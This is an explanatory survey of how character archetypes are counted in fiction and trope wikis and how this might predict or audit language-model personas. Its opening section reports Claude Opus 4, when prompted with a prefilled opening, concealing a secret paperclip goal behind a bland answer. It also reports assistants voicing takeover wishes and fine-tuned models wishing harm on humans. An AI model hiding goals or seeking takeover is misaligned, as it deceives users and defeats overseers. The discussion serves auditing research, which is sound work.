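# Measuring character archetypes in text and in the personas of language models

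## What it means for a language model to absorb a character type

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Much of that text is about people, such as characters in novels, politicians making speeches and strangers arguing on web forums, and some of it is about fictional machines. Computational narratology, which studies stories with statistical methods, has methods for counting the character types in a body of text, comparing characters and placing them on a map of traits. A separate and more recent line of research treats an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT as a character that the underlying model learned from its training text. If that view is even roughly right, measuring the characters in a training corpus (the body of text a model learns from) might help to forecast how an assistant will behave or to check an existing one, though how much it helps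 is an open question.

In a small demonstration in *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, what makes it different from other AI assistants. They also wrote the start of its reply, as if the model were reasoning in private: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". Claude Opus 4 gave making paperclips as the goal. It went on to plan, still in the private reasoning, how to keep paperclips out of the conversation, and then gave a bland, helpful public answer.

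Making vast numbers of paperclips is a stock goal of rogue AIs in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal. They suggest instead that the model drew a plausible secret from the fictional AIs in its training text. That seems right, but the half-sentence already presupposes a secret goal, and a human novelist asked to finish it might well write "paperclips" too. So the demonstration is decent evidence that the model has learned the type, but very weak evidence that Claude Opus 4 tends to behave like it when nobody has written the opening words.

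### Archetype, trope, role and persona

An archetype here means a recurring type of character, such as the hero, the trickster or the rebellious machine. Jungian psychology uses the word for an inherited unconscious pattern, but nothing below depends on that idea. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) describes narratology, the study of narrative structure, as a search for patterns such as archetypes, plot sequences and roles.

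*Character*, an entry in a handbook of narratology hosted by the University of Hamburg, explains how readers use character types. A text gives only a few facts about a fictional character, and readers fill in the rest from what they know of people, other stories and stock figures like the rich miser or the mad scientist. Similarly, a model can be said to have absorbed a type if a few of the type's features in a text are enough for the model to supply the others. The paperclip sentence, for example, mentioned an AI and a secret and left a blank for the model to fill.

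HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), shows how archetype, trope, role and persona differ. HAL makes pleasant conversation in a soft voice and plays chess with the crew. It reads the lips of two astronauts as they discuss disconnecting it, then kills everyone aboard except one man, who shuts it down. Marks and colleagues name HAL and the Terminator as bad role models for an AI.

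In the film, HAL's archetype is the rebellious machine. The accompanying novel explains the killings as the result of contradictory orders and makes HAL much more sympathetic, so someone labelling characters from the book could reasonably hesitate to apply that archetype.

A trope is a recurring story device. TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalogue tropes, includes plot tricks, setups and narrative structures as well as character types, so anyone who wants to count characters has to pick out the character tropes, which describe a person or agent. The TV Tropes page for *2001*, for example, lists spaceships that spin to imitate gravity, along with "Affably Evil" and "Creepy Monotone", which both describe HAL. The contributors add that "Creepy Monotone" fits only loosely because HAL's voice is more expressive than the humans' voices, a qualification that a yes-or-no count of labels would leave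 out.

A character's role is what the character does for the plot, whatever their personality. HAL is the antagonist for most of *2001*. The wiki's label for a story's main opponent is "Big Bad", and its contributors give it both to HAL and to the leopard that menaces the ape-men in the film's prehistoric opening, though the two have almost nothing else in common. A role can also change while the character stays recognisably the same. In the sequel, *2010*, HAL becomes a helper when it accepts its own destruction so that a human crew can escape. According to the handbook entry, one character can perform several roles, and several characters can share one.

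Here, "persona" applies only to language models and means the stable traits, values and manner that a model expresses as one speaker. The film character HAL has a personality but no persona in this sense. If a user asks a chat model to talk like HAL, the model expresses a HAL persona until the role-play ends. The persona that users normally meet is the Assistant. Marks and colleagues use "persona" a little more broadly, for any character a model can simulate. The narrower use makes it easier to distinguish a convincing impression of HAL from an assistant that has actually become more like HAL.

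### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and characters can enter at each of them.

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, developers cut a huge corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the beginning of a document and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really did come next would have been more probable. Over a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it reduces the loss

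$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The formula is the same for a murder mystery and a dishwasher manual, but a model cannot predict the mystery well without learning patterns in how detectives and murderers behave. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants himself. Continuing the story sensibly requires some representation of what each of them wants and knows. Text-prediction training produces a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained as an assistant.

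*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much text was used to train a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining, a shorter stage of text prediction on selected documents, used 100 billion, under 2% of that. It concentrated on code, mathematics and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning included to prepare the models for later training. The models were trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on their size, to handle long documents.

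"Midtraining" is a loose term. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically on more specialised data with some general text kept in the mixture. The paper reports controlled experiments on models of up to one billion parameters. In the largest model, a midtraining mixture containing 20% code reduced the loss on Python, after a final round of training on Python, from 2.174 to 1.888, while a mathematics mixture left it almost unchanged, at 2.175. Adding more specialised data late in training did not make up for missing an earlier start. If characters work the same way, counting how often they appear in the whole corpus is not enough, because it also matters when in training they appear. This is a guess, since the experiments measured prediction loss on subjects such as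 code and mathematics, not personality. Anthropic has used a midtraining phase to train on stories about AIs that behave well.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they score well. The Olmo team trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. Most post-training material is dialogue in which the model writes one side. The Assistant exists in rough form even before post-training. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt of fourteen sample conversations that was enough to get helpful replies from a model.

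The Olmo team used the same base models, and therefore the same pretraining corpus, to produce one line of models that reasons at length before answering and another that replies briefly and directly. The two lines differ more in manner than in values, but this difference still limits what anyone could predict from the corpus alone.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Each layer produces a long list of them for every token. Unlike parameters, which are fixed after training, activations depend on the text. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a high-dimensional space and look for a direction $v$ along which activations differ between, say, sarcastic and sincere text. For a new activation $a$, the product $a \cdot v$ then gives a measure of sarcasm. This measure might only reflect the topic of the conversation, so researchers also add the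 pattern to the activations and see how the output changes. Marks and colleagues describe work in which injecting a pattern that was strongly active on text about sarcastic humans made the Assistant sarcastic. This is better evidence than the measure alone that the model uses the pattern when it writes.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"The model has learned the rogue AI archetype" could mean at least four different things, and each of them calls for its own measurement.

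*Corpus prevalence* is how common the archetype is in the training text. For an archetype $k$ and a corpus $D$,

$$\text{prevalence}(k, D) = \frac{\text{units of } D \text{ that contain } k}{\text{all units of } D}.$$

Anyone counting how often a character type appears in a training corpus has to choose a unit. HAL appears in two films and a handful of novels, but also in a large number of reviews, jokes and forum threads, so counting works and counting documents will give very different answers. The version of the corpus matters too. The Olmo team started from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and trained on a mix of about 6 trillion, in which they repeated some material to give it more weight (upsampling), so a count on the pool doesn't measure what the model was trained on. The person or program that assigns the labels will also make mistakes, and the error rate has to be estimated separately.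 According to the handbook entry, popular fiction relies heavily on stock types while literary fiction tends to avoid them, so a labeller with a list of archetypes will probably describe thrillers better than Chekhov's stories. The ready-made counts on trope wikis cover only what fans chose to write up.

*Portrayal* is whether the model can play the archetype at all. To measure it, researchers ask for the character in several ways, and judges who do not know the request identify the character in the output. Failure on one prompt proves little, because a different prompt might have worked. The paperclip demonstration is an example of portrayal, since the researchers supplied the cue.

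The *default* is how often the archetype's traits appear when nobody asks for them. Measuring it takes a fixed set of ordinary prompts, many sampled answers to each with no prewritten openings, and a rate with a margin of error. The result depends on the prompts, because an assistant can be harmless in coding questions and strange in long emotional conversations. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and maximise paperclip production. Their report is closer to a measure of the default than the completed half-sentence is, although it gives "sometimes" rather than a rate.

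The last quantity is the *fine-tuning effect*, the change in the default that a particular round of further training brings about. If $M$ is the model before training, $M_F$ the model after training on a dataset $F$, and $d_k$ the default rate of archetype $k$, then

$$\Delta_k(F) = d_k(M_F) - d_k(M).$$

Measuring absorption takes at least two models, and preferably several training runs and a control run on similar but harmless data. The control is worth including. In one result that Marks and colleagues review, models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm humans. When the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, this broad change did not appear, although the code was the same. This can happen without a villain in either dataset, so counting villains in $F$ would have missed it.

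The first of these quantities does not guarantee the last, because the steps between them can fail. Murderers are common in fiction and a large model can presumably write one easily, yet an assistant does not threaten people by default, because post-training works against it. Developers may also want an assistant to have traits that are rare in stories. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. Experiments are needed to find out whether prevalence helps explain defaults or fine-tuning effects for character types a model can already portray.

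### Prediction and audit

A prediction here means a forecast made before fine-tuning. The forecaster may look at the pretraining corpus, the base model and the planned fine-tuning data, and must write down which traits will change, by roughly how much and on which prompts. After the developers train the model, someone compares the forecast with the measured $\Delta_k(F)$.

A few striking correct forecasts would not be enough. A forecaster who always predicted that the model would turn into a villain would be right about the insecure code and wrong about most ordinary fine-tuning. The forecasts have to cover many training runs, including those in which nothing changes, and their average error has to be smaller than that of simple alternatives. One alternative is to always forecast no change, and a more accurate one is to have a person read the fine-tuning examples and guess, without any character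 measurements. If measuring archetypes in the corpus does not improve on that person's guess, it is not worth the effort. Explanations made after the fact do not count either, and that includes the account of the paperclips, even if it is plausible.

An audit examines a finished model, whatever its history. A successful audit finds the traits that are present and rarely reports ones that are absent, and it should do this better than simply questioning the model would. Testing an audit requires models whose traits are already known. For example, a team can train a trait into some models and not others, then give them all to auditors who do not know which is which.

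Auditors can examine a model's answers, its activations or both. Marks and colleagues are fairly optimistic about using activations. They argue that post-trained models largely reuse patterns formed in pretraining, so text about deceptive humans should help auditors locate deception in the Assistant. They also acknowledge that the evidence may be biased, because the reused patterns may be the ones that are easiest to interpret with current tools. An audit that compares a model only with fictional characters could miss a trait that arose during post-training and has no counterpart in fiction.

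The two tasks also need different access. Auditing a model's answers requires only the ability to chat with it, and recording its activations requires its parameters. Predicting from a corpus requires the corpus, which many developers don't release. But the Olmo 3 team released the training data for every stage, along with intermediate versions of the models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar release for a newer model, including its data mixtures and a saved version from each major stage. With such releases, outsiders can count the character types in the training text and then check whether the model's defaults change from stage to stage.

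## From folktale roles to statistical character types, 1928 to 2014

Counting the character types in a training corpus requires a list of types. The list can come from literary theory, or from a statistical method that sorts the characters into groups, which people then interpret. Scholars tried both approaches long before chatbots existed. The list programmers have borrowed most often is probably the one the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp published in 1928.

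### One folktale in two schemes

Propp's *Morphology of the Folktale* covers only 100 Russian fairy tales, from a collection by Alexander Afanasyev. *ProppLearner* (Finlayson, 2015) quotes an example from the book in which a tsar gives the hero an eagle that carries him to another kingdom. In other tales, an old man gives a horse or a sorcerer gives a little boat, and the gift plays the same role in the story. Propp called a character's action a function when classified by what it contributes to the story. He counted receiving money as one function when a hero gets 100 rubles from his father and buys a wise cat, which begins an adventure, and as a different function when a hero is rewarded for bravery at the end of one.

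Propp listed 31 functions, which tend to come in a fixed order. A villain harms someone in the family early on, the hero leaves home, and after fights and pursuits there is usually a wedding. He derived seven roles from the functions that typically belong to the same character. These are the Hero, the Villain, the Helper, the Donor (who supplies a magical object), the Dispatcher (who sends the hero off), the Princess (the person the hero seeks, not necessarily a woman) and the False Hero (who tries to collect the hero's reward).

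Afanasyev's short tale "Nikita the Tanner" has few enough characters to label them all. A dragon takes a tsar's daughter as tribute. She coaxes the dragon into revealing that one man, a tanner named Nikita, is stronger than it is, and she gets word to her parents. The tsar and tsarina beg Nikita to fight, and he refuses. They then send him five thousand children, whose tears change his mind. Nikita wraps himself in hemp and pitch so that the dragon cannot eat him, defeats it, harnesses it to a plough and finally drowns it in the sea. Then he goes back to his hides. In Propp's terms, the abduction is the villainy, the begging is the mediation (the hero learns of the misfortune) and Nikita's change of mind is the beginning counteraction. Departure, struggle and victory follow, but Nikita takes no reward.

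In 1966 the linguist Algirdas Julien Greimas reworked Propp's seven roles into six, which he called actants. *Existentialist Roots of Narrative Actants* (Herman, 2000) traces the word to another linguist, Lucien Tesnière, who had compared the sentence to a small drama with the verb as the action and the nouns as participants. Greimas treated a whole story like such a sentence. A subject wants an object, a sender sets the task and a receiver benefits from it, while a helper assists the subject and an opponent hinders it. Propp's Donor and Helper both become helpers, and his Villain and False Hero both become opponents. The two schemes differ mainly in scope, since Greimas meant his actants for all stories and not only for Russian fairy tales.

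A reasonable labelling of the tale looks like this:

| In the tale | Propp | Greimas |
|---|---|---|
| Nikita | Hero | Subject |
| The dragon | Villain | Opponent |
| The tsar's daughter | Princess | Object |
| The tsar and tsarina | Dispatcher | Sender and receiver |
| The five thousand children | Dispatcher, or no role | Sender or helper |
| The hemp and pitch | No role | Helper |

Even here, some roles are debatable. Finlayson asks whether the children are Dispatchers or merely instruments of the tsar and tsarina. The daughter finds out who can beat the dragon, so she is arguably a Helper as well, and Propp did allow one character several roles. Neither scheme records that Nikita is a craftsman whose hands shake when the tsar walks in.

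Greimas's wider scope also makes his roles less specific. As Herman notes, "opponent" covers both Claudius in *Hamlet* and the Devil in *The Brothers Karamazov*, so the label alone gives readers very little information about a character. TECFA's *Actancial model*, a teaching page from the University of Geneva, adds that the six actants can describe a whole story only if it is simple, such as a myth or a quest, though they can describe single actions in many other stories.

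### Archetypes in Jung and Frye

The Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung used the word "archetype" differently, for a disposition to form certain images that he thought all people inherit. These images include the mother, the wise old man, the trickster and the shadow, which stands for the side of ourselves that we don't acknowledge. His main evidence was that similar figures turn up in the dreams and myths of people who, he argued, could not have learned them from one another. But similar figures can also come from retelling or from shared experience, such as having a mother, so recurrence alone doesn't show that they are inherited. Jung also distinguished the archetype itself, an empty form that nobody observes directly, from the images it produces, which makes it hard to say what finding would count against his theory.

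In *Anatomy of Criticism* (1957), the Canadian critic Northrop Frye defined an archetype as an image or figure that recurs in literature often enough for readers to recognise it as a convention. Unlike Jung, he saw no need for a collective unconscious to explain this. He sorted stories into comedy, romance, tragedy and irony, each with its stock figures, a scheme that researchers tested with language models in 2026. Comedy, for example, has a boastful impostor, a self-deprecating character who gets the better of him, a buffoon and a churl. Frye's definition is much better suited to counting than Jung's because it only requires that the figures recur in texts. It is also more relevant to language models, which can learn conventions from text but do not inherit a human psyche.

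### Recovering Propp's scheme by computer

Propp did his analysis by hand, which raises the question of whether other people would label the tales as he did. Yarlott and Finlayson (2016) found that trained annotators agree well on tales with a single plot line. They measured agreement partly with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of assigned labels that are right and $R$ is the share of true cases that received the label. With one annotator as the reference for the other, it was above 0.8 for roles and above 0.75 for functions. So people can learn the scheme. Whether it is in the tales for anyone to find, with or without Propp's book, is a harder question.

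*Inferring Propp's Functions from Semantically Annotated Text* (Finlayson, 2016) describes a program that looked for the functions in 15 of the tales, which total 18,862 words in English translation. Annotators first marked the events and their order, who did what to whom, the dictionary sense of each word, Propp's roles, and how good or bad each event was for the hero. The program started with each tale as a chain of separate events and merged similar ones. In the first round, it merged events with similar verbs, such as "kidnap" and "seize", if the characters involved had compatible roles. In the next round, it merged groups of events that came at similar points in the story and were equally good or bad for the hero. A filter then removed anything that did not reflect a similarity between tales.

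The program recovered eight of the 14 function groups. Its F1 was about 0.8 for villainy, for struggle and victory, and for reward, but only 0.53 for pursuit. Finlayson also compared the whole grouping with Propp's using the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance-level agreement. It scored 0.51 on the strictest count and 0.71 on the most lenient, which leaves out generic verbs such as "say" and "go". Dialogue is a serious gap, since characters in these tales can threaten, dispatch or reward each other by speaking. Also, 90 of the 276 functions that annotators marked had no matching event in the text. For example, Nikita never says that he will fight, so the annotators marked his weeping instead.

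The rules for merging came from Propp's account of how he compared tales, and people had supplied the roles. So the experiment is good evidence that a program can follow Propp's procedure, at least for fights and kidnappings, but weak evidence that someone who had never heard of Propp would find the same functions.

Jahan, Mittal and Finlayson (2021), in *Inducing Stereotypical Character Roles from Plot Structure*, reversed the problem by supplying the functions and having a program find the roles. Their collection was larger, with 46 tales and about 109,000 tokens, but they left two tales out of this step because of errors in the role labels. They used existing software to identify the characters, then gave each character a list of 31 ones and zeros recording whether the character appeared in the sentences for each function. The fullest version added the words that the tale uses to refer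 to the character.

Jahan and colleagues sorted the characters with k-means, which places $k$ centres among the characters, assigns each character to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its characters, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They then used the human labels to match each group to a role. They dropped the False Hero, who appears only twice, and added a group for minor characters.

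| Role | Labelled characters | F1, functions only | F1, functions and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 58 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Villain | 97 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Donor | 28 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Helper | 50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Princess | 27 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Dispatcher | 20 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Other | 282 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The overall F1 for the fullest version is 0.58, but the many minor characters raise that figure. The unweighted average across the six roles is 0.49, and the adjusted Rand index is only 0.29. A version that used only plot functions barely identified the Princess, while one that used only the words for each character scored 0.70 on her, presumably because the tales keep calling her a princess.

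This is also somewhat circular, because many of Propp's functions are defined partly by role, such as the hero's departure or the villain's defeat. Whoever marks the functions has already decided who the hero and the villain are. Jahan and colleagues do show that a character's functions carry information about the character's role. But marking Propp's functions by hand in trillions of tokens is impractical, so a method for a training corpus has to start from unannotated text.

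### Hidden types in film summaries

Bamman, O'Connor and Smith (2013), in *Learning Latent Personas of Film Characters*, inferred hidden character types from 42,306 Wikipedia film summaries with a median length of about 176 words. They wanted a set of types that was finer than Jung's archetypes and included stereotypes. They call a character's hidden type a persona, a usage unrelated to the persona of a language model.

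Software first parsed the grammar of each summary and matched names and pronouns to characters. It then collected the verbs for what each character does, the verbs for what others do to the character, and the nouns and adjectives that describe the character. For Nikita, it might collect "refuse" and "tear" as things he does, "beg" and "entreat" as things others do to him, and "tanner" as a description. A reader probably couldn't guess from those words that he kills a dragon. Lists this short are typical, with an average per character of 3.4 verbs for what the character does, 2.0 for what others do to the character, and 2.1 descriptions. Bamman and colleagues kept only common words and characters with at least three such words, which left 120,345 characters.

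With so few words per character, two villains may have none in common. One strangles people and the other impales them. The model therefore also learns topics, groups of words that tend to occur in similar contexts, and describes each type by its topics. In the paper's toy example, zombies mostly eat and kill, others mostly kill them, and the words that describe them have to do with death. The probability that a character of type $p$ gets the word $w$ in slot $s$ (doing, undergoing or description) is

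$$P(w \mid p, s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \psi_{p,s}(k)\,\phi_k(w),$$

where $\psi_{p,s}(k)$ is how heavily type $p$ draws on topic $k$ in that slot, and $\phi_k(w)$ is the probability of the word within the topic.

Researchers choose the number of types and topics but don't define them. The program repeatedly draws a new type for each character, with higher odds for types that are common among the film's other characters and that make this character's words likely. It redraws each word's topic in a similar way, and starts collecting results after 10,000 rounds. A second version of the model also uses the film's genre and the actor's age and gender, so a 25-year-old man in an action film starts out more likely to be classed as an action hero than as a valley girl.

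Some of the resulting types make immediate sense. With 100 types, Batman in *The Dark Knight* is grouped with Jason Bourne and Iron Man, and the Joker with Dracula. But Clarice Starling, the FBI trainee in *The Silence of the Lambs*, shares a type with Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal she interviews, and Bourne belongs to different types in two of his films. The topics also vary in coherence. One consists of "flirt", "reconcile", "date", "dance" and "forgive", another of "alien", "child", "governor", "bandit" and "priest".

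To check the types against human judgement, Bamman and colleagues took 72 character tropes from TV Tropes, such as the klutz and the corrupt corporate executive, with 501 characters who exemplify them. For each trope $g$ they found the learned type $c$ that contained most of its characters, and then computed the share of all $N$ characters who were in the right place by this standard:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{g} \max_{c} |g \cap c|.$$

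A model that put every character in one type would get a perfect score, so the fair comparison is with the same types after randomly shuffling the characters among them. The best result, with 25 types, was 43.5%, a third better than shuffling, which implies a chance level of about 33%. In another test, on characters whose names recur in several films, such as Rocky Balboa, the best purity was 63.1%, compared with roughly 44% by chance.

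So the types do pick up something that fans also notice, but not very much of it. Part of the disagreement may be the fault of the tropes, since one character can easily fit several. The grammar software also makes mistakes, and a summary of 176 words leaves out most of what a character does. Bamman and colleagues found that the text-only model was better at telling apart characters from different films than characters within one film, where the information about genre, age and gender helped. I suspect

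 that the text-only types are partly film genres in disguise.

### Separating the character from the author

In novels the author creates a similar problem. If Jane Austen's characters share a vocabulary simply because Austen wrote them, a model like the one for films may sort them by author and miss the differences between them. Bamman, Ted Underwood and Smith addressed this in *A Bayesian Mixed Effects Model of Literary Character* (2014), which covers 15,099 English novels from 1700 to 1899. Their model lets several influences on a word add up. In simplified form,

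$$P(w \mid p, a, s) \propto \exp(\beta_w + \gamma_{a,w} + \eta_{p,s,w}),$$

where $\beta_w$ reflects how common the word is in general, $\gamma_{a,w}$ how much the author $a$ favours it, and $\eta_{p,s,w}$ what the character's type adds. The author term absorbs what all of Austen's characters have in common. The type terms are then free to capture what separates an Austen rake from an Austen heroine, and perhaps to connect the rake with one by another novelist.

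Before the test, a literary scholar wrote down judgements of the form "characters A and B resemble each other more than either resembles C". The new model improved agreement with these judgements, although older models still had strengths. Jahan and colleagues object that the paper did not measure how reliably the method extracts the types themselves.

The correction for author can also remove too much. If a novelist writes only gloomy heroes, the author term will absorb some of the gloom, and a count of gloomy heroes will be too low. That is fine for a literary historian comparing characters across authors, but it is a mistake for someone studying a language model's training data, because the model learns from the gloom even when it is one author's habit.

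### Whether there are types to find

These methods produce as many types as the researcher asks for. Even if characters were spread evenly, with no natural groups, k-means set to seven would still divide them into seven. Bamman and colleagues found no number of types beyond which the fit stopped improving, which would have been some evidence of real groups. Overall agreement with both the tropes and the recurring names kept improving from 25 types to 50 to 100. In the folktales, seven groups usually did best, but the score measured agreement with a list of seven labels, so one would roughly expect that result whether or not the groups were real.

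Literary theorists also have doubts. *Transmedia characters*, an article on characters across different media, describes a broad consensus that characters are more than their functions in a plot. Even as plot roles, Propp's seven may not all apply across cultures. Jahan and colleagues regard the Hero and Villain as fairly universal but the Donor and False Hero as partly specific to a culture.

A defender of types can reply that they are useful summaries and don't have to exist in any deeper sense. Herman, drawing on the narratologist Monika Fludernik, describes a similar later view of actants as expectations that readers use to make sense of what characters do. A summary can be useful even if the borders between types are fuzzy. It seems better to think of types this way, but we still have to test whether they are useful.

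At a minimum, different people should apply the labels in the same way, as trained annotators do with Propp's roles in simple tales. A label should also provide information beyond what was used to assign it. The recurring film names are a modest success here, since a character's type in one film gives some information about the type in the next. A more demanding test would assign types from the first half of each novel and use them to predict what the characters do in the second half. The types would have to predict this better than each character's own earlier behaviour does. That might not be very hard for a character like Nikita, who refuses to fight at first but later does.

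## Trope wikis as a source of counts, 2010 to 2024

While scholars argued over whether character types exist, fans compiled a far longer list of them than Propp's. TV Tropes, the fan wiki that supplied 72 tropes for checking the latent types in film summaries, dates from 2004. *The Simpsons did it* (García-Sánchez, Velez-Estevez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the wiki had nearly 30,000 tropes and more than 80,000 works by 2021. Because volunteers have already done the labelling, its counts are a reasonable starting point for estimating how common a character type is, but they don't measure how common the type is in the text that a language model learns from.

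### From wiki pages to a table

Anyone can edit TV Tropes. A trope's page has a description followed by examples from films, books, games and other media, and a work's page lists its tropes. Descriptions average 277 tokens and examples average 63 in the pages collected for *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (Gala, Khursheed and colleagues, 2020). Moderators check the edits, but there is no measure of how often editors agree with each other. *Chatter* (Baruah and Narayanan, 2024) therefore treats the wiki's labels as noisy.

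A scraper, a program that extracts data from web pages, can turn each example into a row of a table. One row might hold the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the trope "Affably Evil" and an editor's sentences about HAL. HAL's name appears only in those sentences, so the other two columns show that the film has an affable villain but not which character it is. Counting characters instead of works requires the separate pages that the wiki has for some characters.

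*DBTropes* (Kiesel and Grimnes, 2010) presented an early tool that reads the wiki's pages and republishes their content in a format other programs can query. In November 2010, DBTropes had about 16,000 items, about 6,000 of them linked to DBpedia, a database made from Wikipedia (Kiesel, 2010). These links let users combine tropes with more reliable facts such as authors and dates. *Overview of PicTropes, a film trope dataset* (2018) describes a simpler dataset that contains only films and the names of their tropes.

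DBTropes published its last snapshot in July 2016. In *Tropes in Films* (2021), García-Ortega, García-Sánchez and Merelo compared it with the data their program, TropeScraper, collected in April 2020. The number of films had risen from 6,296 to 12,567, the number of tropes from 17,738 to 37,317, and the average number of tropes per film from 22 to 83.

Some of that growth comes from a change in the software. The first version of TropeScraper read only the films' pages and missed many very common tropes. The later version also read the tropes' own pages, including the subpages that list examples of the most popular tropes, and took days to run instead of hours. García-Sánchez and colleagues used data collected with the earlier method before the end of 2019 and found an average of 48 tropes per film. The wiki can hardly have grown by 70% in a few months, so most of the gap between 48 and 83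 presumably comes from the change in software.

The 2020 table also contains entries that are not tropes. The most common entry is "AmericanFilms", and "HorrorFilms" and "FilmsOfThe1980s" are near the top. These are index pages that the scraper mistook for tropes. García-Ortega and colleagues also write that 43 of the top fifty tropes in 2020 did not exist in 2016. Those 43 include "Big Bad" and "Chekhov's Gun", which are staples of the site, so it seems much more likely that the earlier snapshot missed them than that storytelling changed so much in four years.

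### Counting male and female words

Gala and colleagues used the text of the examples as well as the labels. They collected 40,435 titles from film, television and literature, with 29,457 tropes and 1,919,844 examples, and asked which tropes lean male or female. For each trope $i$ they joined the description and all the examples into one long document. They then counted the words that appear in a list of 222 male and female pairs, such as "his" and "her" or "actor" and "actress". If $f_i$ is the number of female words and $m_i$ the number of male words, the first step of the score is

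$$d_i = \frac{f_i / (f_i + m_i)}{0.32},$$

where 0.32 is the share of female words among all the gendered words in the dataset. The final score $g_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which $d_i$ lies above or below the average trope. Scores run from −1.84 for the most male trope to 4.02 for the most female one.

Dividing by 0.32, the usual share of female words, makes the score relative. A trope with 48 female words and 52 male ones has a $d_i$ of 1.5, even though male words outnumber female ones. Gala and colleagues checked the word list against 150 random examples that they labelled by hand. The list reached an F1 of 0.86 for male examples and 0.75 for female ones, which seems good enough for averages over many examples.

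"Damsel in Distress" leans female with a score of 2.7, while "Evil Genius" (−1.3) and "Robot War" (−1.6) lean male. The wiki had 108 male evil geniuses and 15 female. Sport, war and science fiction lean male, while romance, horror and musicals lean female. An algorithm sorted the words of strongly gendered tropes into 75 topics. The 45 that leaned male covered subjects such as science, religion, war and money, while the 30 that leaned female were more often about looks, sex and motherhood. Titles with low IMDb ratings also had more strongly gendered tropes than those with high ratings, with an average distance from zero of 0.73 compared with 0.49. The link between tropes and the author's gender was weaker. A program given only a book's tropes predicted the author's gender correctly 71% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common gender.

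The score depends on how fans describe fiction, which can differ from what the fiction contains. An entry for "Damsel in Distress" will often mention the man who rescues her, and his pronouns count too. Gala and colleagues also sampled 256 contributors who gave their age and gender on their profiles. The median age was 20, and 64% were male. If young men prefer to write about male characters, some of the imbalance comes from the contributors. Comparisons between tropes are probably more reliable than the overall ratio, because such a preference would shift most tropes' scores in the same direction.

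### Popular works have longer lists

The dataset of García-Sánchez and colleagues covers 10,766 films. Half have 29 tropes or fewer, and one has 677. The dataset includes 4,735 films from after 2000 but only 677 from 1940 or earlier, and recent films also have more tropes each. García-Sánchez and colleagues think that editors have examined old films less thoroughly, and they warn against concluding that old films were simpler. Neither pattern alone proves a bias, since studios may have made fewer films in the 1930s, and a blockbuster with a dozen heroes may contain more tropes than a quiet drama.

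Comparing counts for the same film over time gives better evidence. Between the snapshots of 2016 and 2020, *The Matrix* (1999) went from 691 tropes to 1,861, and *Return of the Jedi* (1983) went from 311 to 1,926, though the films had not changed. The more thorough scraper explains part of the increase, but it applied to both films, so it doesn't easily explain why one list grew less than threefold and the other sixfold. The most likely explanation is that the several new *Star Wars* films Disney released in those years sent fans back to the old ones. Uneven gaps in the 2016 snapshot may also have contributed.

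This bias grows when researchers study combinations of tropes. García-Sánchez and colleagues built a network that links two tropes if they occur in the same film, with more weight for each film they share. They used an algorithm to find groups of closely linked tropes, and reported that these groups match particular genres and differ in ratings and popularity. A film with $n$ tropes contributes $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The film with 29 tropes therefore contributes 406 pairs and the one with 677 contributes 228,826, so one fan favourite adds as many pairs as about 560 typical films. The study normalises the links for how common each trope is, which only partly corrects the bias. García-Sánchez and colleagues accept the bias because they want to help writers find ideas for popular films, but it is a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what is in a training corpus.

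The wiki is also skewed towards English-language culture. The "AmericanFilms" index covers 6,591 of the 12,567 films in the 2020 table, though the United States makes far less than half of the world's films.

Editors record the tropes they notice but cannot record that they looked for a trope and did not find it. A missing entry can therefore mean that the trope is absent or that nobody recorded it. Suppose an archetype $k$ appears in a share $q_k$ of all works, and editors record it in a fraction $r_k$ of those. Leaving aside mistaken labels, the wiki will show a share of about $q_k r_k$. If mad scientists appeared in 10% of works and editors recorded 80% of them, the wiki would show 8%. If tired office workers appeared in 20% of works but editors recorded only 30% of them, it would show 6%, and the rarer type would look more common. Estimating $r_k$ would require people to check a random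 sample of works, including obscure ones, against a fixed list of tropes.

### Programs that look for tropes

A program that recognised tropes reliably could fill those gaps. Researchers have used the wiki's labels to test such programs on synopses, video clips and screenplays.

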